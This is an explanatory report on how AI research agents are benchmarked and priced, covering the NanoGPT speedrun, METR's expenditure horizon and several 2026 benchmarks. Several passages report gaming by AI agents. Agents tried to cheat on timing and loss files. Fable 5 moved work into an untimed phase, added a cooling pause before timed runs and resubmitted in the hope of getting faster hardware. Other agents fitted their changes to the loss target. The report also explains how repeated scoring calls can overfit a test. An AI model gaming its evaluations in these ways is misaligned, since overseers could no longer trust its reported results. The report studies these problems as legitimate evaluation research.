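The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and a fixed collection of web text. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls to 3.28 on a sample held back from training. Contestants may change the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the low-level code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

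This is a small version of pretraining, the most expensive stage in building a large language model, and some of the results have carried over to much larger models. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that updates a model's parameters during training), which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

Most records were less original. In an April 2026 analysis, METR classified the first 77 by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. Together, these records made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. These factors multiply, so imports produced a little over half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Muon was the only new idea in the first 20 records, but a third of the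 later records introduced one.

The speedrun is still a limited stand-in for frontier research. Its model has 124 million parameters, and a trick that helps at that size may not help at 100 billion. The speedrun also tests only pretraining, which is one part of AI development.

By April 2026, four records were credited jointly to an AI system and a human. One of these systems, Station, found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep but found them similar to other recent records, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than humans. The records show that agents can improve the code, but the agents' developers did not disclose how much they spent or how many attempts failed, so the cost of an improvement is not publicly known.

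### The expenditure horizon

In *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), METR proposed to measure that cost against the cost of human work. If s_A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human's, the expenditure horizon is

sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

which is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well.

Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% speedup, so s_H(x) is a straight line. An agent achieves a 0.8% speedup with its first $500, reaches 1.2% at $2,000 and then finds nothing more. A person would achieve 0.2% at $500 and 0.8% at $2,000. The person catches up at $3,000, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. If only one of them can do the work, a $1,000 project should go to the agent and a $10,000 project to the person.

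The calculation requires the agent's whole curve but only the local slope of the human curve. It also uses more information than a test of whether the agent beat one human result, because a 0.4% gain still counts even if the human reached 1%.

### What people spend on a 1% speedup

METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They estimated that six of these records had taken 142 hours of work in total. Those six improvements added up to 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14.5 hours. The rate varied widely between records. One took 5 hours and yielded 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and yielded 0.3%. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed.

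METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from the code changes and discussions. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the six records from the interviews was 37% below the contributors' total. Scaling up all the estimates to correct for this gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The rate has been steady since January 2025, even though training time has fallen by more than half, so a straight line describes human progress reasonably well for small improvements. It would not fit the whole history. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost only about $200 in the early months, when contestants could import ideas that other people had already paid to develop.

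The $2,500 estimate may well be too low. One contributor reported spending about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, which is more than the six records' average of 24 hours. The estimate also leaves out people who tried but never set a record.

METR ignored what humans spent on experiments, but this makes much less difference. Each contributor used $3,000 to $4,000 of GPU time across all their records. For the contributor with 18 records, that is roughly $170 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of labor.

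### Six agent runs from record 78

METR gave six models one run each, starting from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and takes 85.56 seconds, so a 1% speedup saves less than a second. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including model calls and GPU time. The agents had four machines with eight H100s each, and the scaffold prompted them to continue if they tried to finish too early.

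Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so an evaluator who counted only tokens would have priced a $10,000 run at about $1,000 to $3,000. The human contributors, by contrast, spent long hours thinking and ran most experiments on a single GPU. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

METR let the agents edit some files but protected the ones that measured time and calculated the loss, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task. It had also abandoned a set of runs that started from record 12. In one, Opus 4.7 said it would "apply known speedrun improvements", then used ideas from later records. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none knew any.

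The estimated horizons ranged from $0 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

### Gains that did not survive re-validation

All six runs had appeared to make progress. Training time varies between repetitions, so an agent that tests hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will record gains by chance alone. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 variants. METR therefore did at least 40 re-runs of every solution reported as an improvement and of the top three solutions for every $500 of spending.

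After these checks, the final programs of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting point. The two strongest models still showed gains, but these were smaller than the sum of the improvements measured during the runs: about 1.5% rather than 2% for Opus 4.8, and about 1% rather than 1.6% for GPT-5.5. Noise probably explains most of the difference, although overlapping changes would also yield less together than separately.

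To check whether the gains were useful, METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the ten main changes by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. He would have accepted seven. He called GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code the "coolest one". GPT-5.5 found the opportunity by studying the timing of individual steps in its logs. The maintainer would also have accepted Opus 4.8's shorter training schedule, which gave a larger share of the steps to the final stage.

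The rejected changes included two that were fitted too closely to the target. Opus 4.8 let training run past the end of its schedule and stop as soon as the loss reached 3.28, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network when the loss came within 0.001 of that value. These changes save time in this competition but are brittle. The maintainer described many of the acceptable changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

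The acceptable ideas, 70% of the total, accounted for about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Counting only those ideas, the gains were 0.9% and 0.5%, which people could achieve for about $2,250 and $1,250 at METR's rate. The headline horizons do not include this correction.

### Why running an agent twice does not double the gain

If an agent beats a person at $1,000, it might seem that a buyer with $2,000 could simply run it twice and get twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why this fails in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but reaches only the low ones. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

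apples remaining = λ · exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Only human spending appears in the term for the high apples.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those at ten times the human rate, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000. Working alone, each would pick the following share of the tree:

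| Spending | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent's horizon is about $3,400. With its first $2,000, it finds 26% of the possible improvements, but another $2,000 adds less than four percentage points because few easy improvements are left. The result is the same whether the agent continues the same run or starts a new one and somebody merges the results, since both runs draw on the same set of improvements. A person gains 15 points from the second $2,000.

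The model also implies that a horizon depends on who worked on the problem before. People pick high and low apples at the same rate, so earlier human work doesn't change the mix of apples left, and the horizon stays at $3,400. But after the agent has done $2,000 of work, only about 5% of the remaining apples are within its reach. A person would then make faster progress from the first dollar, so the agent's horizon would be zero. This matters for METR's runs because record 78 already includes some improvements by AI systems.

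A buyer who can hire both should switch from the agent to a person once the next dollar would achieve as much if spent on the person, rather than paying the agent until its horizon. In this example, the switch comes after $1,350. By then the agent has picked 22% of the apples, which a person would have needed about $2,510 to pick. The buyer saves $1,160, only a third of the horizon, so the horizon is a poor guide to an agent's economic value.

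Cunningham and Shetty point out several simplifications in the model. In practice, human discoveries can create new openings for agents, agents speed up the people who use them, and researchers have to share scarce computing power. METR's curves also may not fit the model. Agent progress did slow sharply compared with the human line, as the model predicts. But METR describes the newer AI models' gains as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of spending added a similar amount, and such a curve has no ceiling. One run per AI model, ending at $10,000, cannot show whether the agents had run out of improvements they could find or were just slow to find more.

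### How much the horizon depends on the human estimate

Because the human cost is so uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons at two other prices. Dividing each horizon by the price of a 1% speedup gives the speedup at that crossing.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
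| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that an error in the human estimate changes the horizon much more than it changes the speedup at the crossing, and that it roughly preserves the ranking of models. Both claims hold between $2,500 and $10,000. The agents' curves are nearly flat there, so the horizon is approximately the agent's total gain multiplied by the human price. Opus 4.8's horizon of $14,400 exceeds the spending limit on a run, so the calculation has to extend its curve past that limit.

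At a human cost of $1,000 per 1%, both claims fail. The speedup at the crossing falls to about 0.1%, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8. People are cheap enough to overtake the agents before the agents have found most of their improvements. This case may not be realistic, since the $2,500 estimate is more likely too low than too high, but it shows how abruptly the horizon can change.

The inefficient scaffold raises a similar problem. METR says that a cheaper one would not change the horizons dramatically. If better management of experiments cut all costs to a fifth, Opus 4.8 would reach 1.3% for $660 instead of $3,300. If it still stopped at 1.5%, its horizon would rise only to $3,750, which supports METR's claim. But at the lower human price, the horizon would rise from $120 to at least $1,300. The savings could also pay for a run five times as long, and METR's argument depends on such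 a run finding little more.

AI companies may have trained their models on the speedrun, which could also distort the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train on it. METR mentions that such a model could do unusually well at first and appear more capable than it is on new problems, or it could have an unusually short horizon. Testing several unrelated problems would reduce the risk, but each would need its own estimate of human cost.

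The measure will also stop working if agents improve enough to beat people at every budget, because it will then have no finite value. It becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. The ratio of human cost to agent cost for a given improvement, which METR also lists, would remain meaningful however far ahead the agent was.

### Newer models at equal time, experiments and tokens

METR's runs did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) points out. The AI company Prime Intellect tested all three in a larger experiment of 153 runs with 18 models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) uses a variant called the optimizer speedrun. Contestants can change only settings related to the optimizer, as Bakouch (2026) of Prime Intellect explains in *the era of (auto) research*. The score is the number of training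 steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, so hardware speed does not affect it.

Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. It started with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and had information that a better one existed. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it could not choose, and the average loss had to be below the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. This requirement builds part of METR's re-validation into the run.

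Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. The table shows some of the results, including the share of the 690-step gap to the human record that each model closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
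| Kimi K3, with Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

The last column shows why the final scores do not compare the models at equal budgets. Half of Fable 5's improvement came after the first day, and GPT-5.5 had little more than a day in total. Prime Intellect therefore also compared the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. The order barely changed when the models were compared by experiments instead of hours, so their lead does not come simply from running more experiments in a day.

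Chance still had a large effect. Two runs of the same model with the same scaffold were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, 43 after 100 experiments and 40 after 300,000 output tokens. The 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 after 24 hours is therefore no evidence that one is better at that budget. The gap of more than 200 steps between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is much too large to attribute to chance.

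Choosing the best of three runs also overstates how well every model typically does. If results are normally distributed and two runs differ by 54 steps on average, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three will be about 40 steps better than the typical result, which is what a user who pays for one run should expect. This variability is also a reason for caution about METR's single runs, because a repeat could easily reverse the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose gains differed by only half a percentage point.

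Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, but the best ones handled noisy results better. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, or blamed it for a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and reserved the full eight for promising changes. They also retested old ideas after the recipe had changed, and Fable 5 gained 31 steps from one late retest. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that results vary even with the same seed, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed can reveal a smaller difference for the same cost.

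Fable 5's 17% reduction in steps is not comparable with Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup in METR's test, because Prime Intellect started its agents far behind the human record and METR started them close to it. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones, which the models may have learned about in training. There is also no estimate of human hours for this competition, so an expenditure horizon cannot be calculated from the results. METR's figures probably understate what the newest models could do, since Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better in this competition than the two strongest models METR tested.

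### An audited record and the missing acceleration

A test on a related competition also found an advantage for Fable 5, but an audit showed that part of its apparent gain was not real. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) gave three models five runs each, with 100 million tokens per run, to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single GPU as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing program, which takes 1.98 seconds.

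By the end of its runs, Fable 5 had improved the time by 22.0%, as measured by the timer used during the runs. Fulcrum then took the program from the best run, removed the changes that only affected what the timer measured, and ran it 200 times. The remaining improvement was 7.6%, mainly from training on smaller images at first, a technique already common in other competitions. The agent had also moved work into an untimed setup phase and added a 60-second pause to let the GPU cool before each timed run. In another run, it resubmitted the same program repeatedly in the hope of getting a faster machine.

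Several of these tricks appeared only after the agent had said it was finished and the scaffold had prompted it to continue. In the run with the cooling pause, this happened with half the token budget left. A larger budget can therefore add false gains as well as real ones. Rerunning the program would not expose a trick that works every time.

Faster progress by agents should eventually show up in the public record. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted five NanoGPT records credited to AI. These records had contributed a fairly small share of the total speedup. After a slow period, progress had been regular since September 2025, but METR could not tell whether AI was responsible. Contestants may use agents without saying so, and AI companies may keep their own improvements secret.

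Neither the expenditure horizon nor Prime Intellect's runs measure how people perform when working alongside agents, as most researchers who use agents do. On November 30, 2026, METR published a pilot study of this kind of work, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a fine-tuning script, and METR randomly assigned them to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Because human time is fixed and the model varies, the study can estimate how much a newer model adds to a person's work, but not how a person using either model compares with a person working alone.

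## Limits on experiments, tools and time

METR's speedrun agents spent most of their money on experiments, so a cap on tokens alone would not have limited most of their spending. Some newer research benchmarks therefore limit several resources at once. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng et al., 2026) sets separate limits on time, experiment compute and scored submissions, and publishes the figures for each task.

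FrontierCS 2 has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science. For all but one of them, the team took the code released with a paper and deleted the part that implements the paper's contribution. The agent must write a replacement that beats the deleted code. It works in a sandbox without internet access, so it can't download the original. At any point it can submit a patch (a set of changes to the permitted files) to a separate program called the judge, which runs it on a development suite of test workloads and returns a score. At the end, the agent names one patch as final, and the judge tests it on a suite that includes workloads the agent has never seen. The run passes only if the patch meets the threshold for every metric on all of these workloads.

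Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and the other 11 agents each passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Each agent tried each task only once, so a gap of a few tasks between two agents could be luck.

### One task from start to finish

The SVG-EAR task, named after the method in the original paper, is about generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, in which the model compares each part of the video with the others. SVG-EAR computes some blocks of these comparisons exactly and estimates the rest from averages over clusters. The agent receives the repository with the central functions still declared and called, but without their code. It then has:

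- five hours, on a machine with three processor cores and 12 GiB of memory;
- 15 hours of time on H100 GPUs for its own experiments;
- 25 scored submissions, which run on separate GPUs with a total allowance of 364 hours;
- a final evaluation that may last up to 210 minutes.

The agent writes the missing functions and tests them on its own GPUs. It has five hours and 15 GPU-hours, so it must keep three GPUs busy on average to use the full allowance. It submits promising patches to the judge, which returns a score and the number of development workloads that meet each threshold, but not the original code's score. To pass, a patch must take at most 96% of the original's time and stay close to the original on three measures of image quality.

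Scoring is slow. In the final tests, the programs took more than ten minutes per clip on average. If development clips take as long and the judge scores one patch at a time, 25 submissions would take more than four of the five hours. An agent may therefore run out of time before it reaches the submission limit.

No agent passed. GPT-6 Astra came closest. Its program regularly measured its own estimation error on a small sample and did only enough exact computation to keep that error below a bound. The program was faster than the original on every held-out clip and, on average, closer to the output of full attention, but it missed the image-quality thresholds on two clips. Most of the other agents also met the speed requirement on every clip but failed on image quality.

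### What each limit prevents

The time limit stops an agent from winning simply by running longer. Agents have an advantage if they run experiments in parallel and have a working patch ready before the end. Models that generate text quickly also have an advantage. In five hours, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 900,000 tokens, and one that writes 100 can produce 1.8 million. The task limits do not cap an agent's total tokens, so runs of equal length can differ greatly in cost.

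The limit on experiment compute prevents an agent from trying hundreds of settings by brute force. It rewards cheap tests, such as shorter clips, provided that the results carry over to the full task. The allowances vary widely, as these examples show:

| Task | GPU-hours for experiments | GPU-hours for scoring | Scored submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Fuse Filter (a compact data structure) | none | none | 100 |
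| LRR (repairing unsafe text patterns) | none | 2 | 100 |
| SVG-EAR | 15 | 364 | 25 |
| Continuum (scheduling requests to a language model) | 5 | 192 | 25 |
| MuJoCo Playground (robot control) | 4 | 8.5 | 3 |
| DyT (a change to the transformer architecture) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Separate scoring GPUs keep the agent's jobs from slowing down the measurements and keep the agent from accessing the evaluator. But they also give the agent a second source of compute, because submissions do not count towards the experiment allowance. On SVG-EAR, the scoring allowance is 24 times the experiment allowance. Without a cap on submissions, an agent could run extra experiments by submitting them for scoring. On LRR, the agent can run code on a GPU only by submitting a patch.

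### Why scoring calls need their own limit

Evaluators would have reason to limit scoring even if it were free, because every score reveals something about the test. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator returns the number of correct answers. A program that has no information about the subject can submit random answers, then change one at a time, keeping whichever answer gives the higher score. After 25 submissions it has identified 24 correct answers, and its expected score is about 62. After 100 submissions it has identified all of them, but it would still score about 50 on 100 new questions.

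Research agents rarely probe a test this mechanically, but keeping whichever variant scores best has a similar effect. An agent with more calls can therefore search longer and also fit the test more closely, and which it did cannot be determined from its score alone.

FrontierCS 2's held-out workloads expose much of this fitting, but the submission limit is still needed. Many held-out workloads differ from the development workloads only in details such as random seeds, queries or input graphs, so a patch tuned to the development suite may keep part of its advantage. Scores also help an agent choose between real ideas, so a comparison is unfair if one agent gets more scores than another.

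New workloads also cannot reveal a drawback that no metric measures. On a task about circuits that decide which network packet to send next, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the fastest one. The final score was based on speed and did not account for size. On the largest circuit tested, the design used more logic elements than any other that passed, and it cannot handle queues as large as those the original was built for.

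Some tasks do not need hidden tests. In the one FrontierCS 2 task not built from a paper's code, the agent attacks 200 published cryptographic puzzles. A secret counts as a solution if it meets the stated conditions, and repeated submissions don't change whether it does.

### Equal hours at different prices

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) covers four tasks in language model development and gives the cost of each result. In the compression task, the agent has 24 hours, eight CPU cores, one H100 and a metered pool of compute to write a program that losslessly compresses 100 MB of Wikipedia text. The score is the number of compressed bits per byte of original text, so lower is better. NNCP, a strong existing compressor, scores 1.2435.

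| Model | Bits per byte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.2505 | $443 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3120 | $455 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.3476 | $113 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3748 | $113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3924 | $771 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6128 | $62 |

All of these agents had the same time and hardware, yet their costs differ by a factor of 12. Fable 5.2 produced a compressed file 7% smaller than Gemini 4 Argon's but cost about four times as much. GPT-6 Astra cost nearly seven times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and did slightly worse. The ranking could therefore be quite different at equal cost, but finding out would require new runs, because nobody knows what Argon would have achieved with another $330.

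The compression task lets the agent see the whole text because the scoring rule already penalizes memorization. Vals AI reruns the submitted program in a clean sandbox, checks that it restores every byte, and counts the size of the program and any software it depends on. If an agent hid part of the text in its decompressor, those bytes would count toward the measured size.

More experiments did not guarantee a better result in another task, in which agents improve a small language model's training program. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and ended at 0.9475 bits per byte, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and reached 0.8536 (lower is better). Vals AI attributes the differences to which ideas the agents tested, how long they trained them and how carefully they chose the final program.

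Choosing a design was especially hard when agents had to build a scaffold for a model that grades web applications. Agents could measure their scaffold's agreement with the correct grades on 12 development applications, but they saw only the total across all 12. Vals AI then tested the final version on 24 new applications. GPT-6 Astra chose a design that looked better in development, but the design reached 67.8% agreement on the new applications, ten points below the scaffold built by the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

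After identical scaffolds received noticeably different scores, Qwen 3.8 Max began submitting unchanged copies alongside its new versions to measure the noise. It rejected several changes whose gains were no larger than that noise, and used 45 evaluator runs in total. An agent limited to three submissions, as on some FrontierCS 2 tasks, could not do this. A tight limit on submissions therefore makes lucky scores harder to recognize, although it also makes it harder to overfit to the test.

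Even with a large budget, an agent can make a model worse. In the last task, agents had 30 hours on 16 GPUs to improve an existing model's answers to financial questions, on which it initially scored 35.4%. Of the 27 agents, 18 made submissions that scored lower, though a few were within a point or two. Claude Opus 4.7 cost the most, $2,901, and its submission scored 17.4%. Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original weights with better instructions, which scored 40.0%.

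### Budgets in dollars

FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs published in October 2026, limits experiment spending in dollars instead of GPU-hours. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes 21 machine learning tasks, each of which gives the agent $10, $50 or $200 and 12 hours in a sandbox without a GPU. The agent decides how to divide the money between training compute and data. It sees only a few validation samples, and its score comes from a large hidden test that is deliberately different from those samples.

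| | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | – | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 |

These figures, which Clark calls "boosts", make more sense as the scores at each budget, which is how EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) presents them. Opus 5.5 gained about three points each time its budget doubled, both between $10 and $50 and between $50 and $200, while Kimi K3.1 Pro gained about one. A test at $10 alone would have understated Opus 5.5's lead.

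Opus 5.5 also gained more from the extra money than the human did (13.4 points against 10.1). On RE-Bench, the human experts gained more from larger budgets, but the benchmarks are not directly comparable because a larger budget means more time on RE-Bench and more money for experiments on FrontierML.

A dollar limit lets agents choose their mix of resources, but other limits still apply. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $200 buys 80 hours of GPU time, and an agent would need to keep nearly seven GPUs running throughout the 12 hours to use it all. The wallet also appears to exclude the agent's own reasoning tokens, so the full cost of a $10 run may be well above $10.

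In November, the startup Synthetic Sciences released a different benchmark also called FrontierML. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents get 12 hours and access to H100s but have to devise their own measures of progress, without seeing the criteria for the final score. None of the five models tested reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of its 25 problems. Without a version of the test that provides scores along the way, we can't tell how much the missing feedback contributed to these results.

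### Work left unfinished

Every limit also needs a rule for runs that reach it. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) stops agents on SWE-bench Verified after 250 steps and counts the task as unresolved, whatever the state of the code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives agents 50 minutes and grades the code as it stands at the deadline. If many runs reach the limit, the choice of rule can decide which model wins. Here is a hypothetical example with 100 tasks:

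| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted and correct | 48 | 40 |
| Not submitted, but correct as left | 4 | 18 |
| Score if only submissions count | 48 | 40 |
| Score if work counts as left | 52 | 58 |

Model X leads by eight points if only submissions count, but Model Y leads by six if the evaluator grades whatever code exists when the run ends. Counting only submissions measures whether an agent can solve the problem, recognize that it has done so and submit the result within the limit. This suits automated systems that act only on finished work. Grading the code at the end of the run measures how much correct work the agent has produced, which matters more to a programmer who can finish the job. A model that solves a problem early and then spends its remaining steps checking the solution will look weak if only submissions count. Publishing both scores, along with the share of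 runs that reached the limit, would show how much the results depend on the scoring rule.

Agents can also fail to submit because they can't see how much of the budget is left. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed up to 120 commands per turn in one of its two scaffolds. Without a running count of commands, agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing, so the researchers added one.

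Grading whatever work exists when the limit is reached creates a different risk, because an agent may be halfway through a change. *OPAL* (2026), in which agents improve libraries of formal proofs, therefore warns them to return to a version that compiles once they have used 80% of their turns. A submission does not guarantee that the work is complete, since some agents stopped voluntarily, convinced that they had succeeded, and their work later failed verification.

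FrontierCS 2 gives a run zero if the agent has not saved a final submission. Mang and colleagues apply the same principle when they estimate how agents would perform under smaller cost budgets. At a $10 budget, a run that ended at $8 keeps its result, but one that was still going at $10 counts as a failure, even if the agent had already submitted a winning patch. The FrontierCS 2 curves favor agents that stop early, and probably understate what the others could do if they knew they had only $10. In its curves, AISI instead credits a run from its first correct submission.

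DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because its recorded costs are lower bounds. Mang and colleagues chose the strict rule because development scores are a poor basis for picking a patch at each budget. These scores often drop to zero when a patch fails a check, then recover later. Running the final suite on every saved patch would avoid the problem, but on SVG-EAR each test could take up to 14 GPU-hours.

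## Research agents that leave their budget unspent

In several research evaluations from 2026, agents stopped with the task unsolved and most of their money or processor time unused. These results fit poorly with the view that tight budgets hide capability, since the agents did not use the budget they already had. They are also hard to interpret, because an agent can stop for many reasons.

### Two unpublished research questions

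In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first, "Personas", is about whether changes to a language model's weights can control its character traits separately. The second, "TabPFN", is about designing an alarm that warns, without access to the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

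Each agent had $3,000 in API credits, GPU rental credits, open web access and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The original authors helped set these amounts. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. They could check their spending and the clock at any time, and the researchers encouraged them to use what was left.

The Personas agent used just over a third of its API budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. That is roughly $200 a day, less than a tenth of what the median OpenAI researcher was using in October 2026. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing. The engineering was sound. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken GPU environments without help.

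Two papers are a very small sample. Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was that a paper had a 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept. If that was right for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time, so the low scores and the logs are more informative than the two verdicts.

The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they could compare the papers with their own approach. David Africa wrote, in a side comment that he would have left out of a real review, that the Personas agent "basically misses the point of our paper". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who were on the core team, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and say they want "adversarial collaborators" on future teams. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others can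 judge them.

### How the agents came to stop

Both agents settled on a direction long before they ran short of money or time. The Personas agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests that were weak evidence against any of them. It had started with its most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left it with a less interesting one. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, and wrote a paper about this negative result.

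Agents had shown the same haste in pilot runs, so the researchers told the agents not to start writing for the first 48 hours. But a subagent (another instance of the model, working on part of the task) could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

The agents then revised their drafts repeatedly. A subagent acting as a conference referee reviewed the drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. When it criticized the methods, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could call the paper honest. An agent can meet that standard by editing, without running a better experiment. Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

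One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. In their reports at the original deadline, the agents rated their papers as weak rejects and listed what they would do with more time, so the researchers added 24 hours. The Personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method on three GPUs and stopped when the test failed. The TabPFN agent submitted its final draft with two hours left, still rated a weak reject.

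The TabPFN agent therefore finished with 59% of its API budget unspent but hardly any time left. A larger budget would not have helped at that point, but a longer deadline might have, although the agent had not changed its basic approach in the previous 130 hours.

Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge time because they were trained on human data. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, which a person could not do, but it may plan as if it worked at human speed. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it.

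They also doubt that more experiments would have changed the outcome, because the reviewers mainly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning. The reviews support this only in part. Viet Nguyen asked the TabPFN agent for tests on more real datasets, but said these alone would not change his score. Africa wrote that he would raise his score if his questions were answered well, for example with experiments on whether the results depend on the choice of traits. The Personas agent had almost $2,000 in API credits left to run them.

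### A second model that used all its money

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and began to scale up a solution only when little money remained. The last few hundred dollars paid for the writing. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and, in the researchers' judgment, no new contribution. The agent did find and use a dataset with a real shift, whereas the Opus 4.8 agents had relied mostly on artificial shifts.

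The difference in spending doesn't show that Opus 4.8 gives up earlier than Sol, because the scaffold and the reasoning setting changed along with the model, and one run can't separate their effects. The Codex setup checked the budgets whenever the agent stopped. If money and time remained, another model reviewed the paper and the scaffold restarted the agent with the review. Nothing comparable kept the Opus 4.8 agents working until their money was gone. The new run also used a reasoning setting that coordinates several agents at once.

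This agent used its whole budget and still did not produce a good paper. But Kirgis and colleagues attribute its small experiments partly to the money running out, so the API limit may have affected this agent's result.

### Compute grants sized to each experiment

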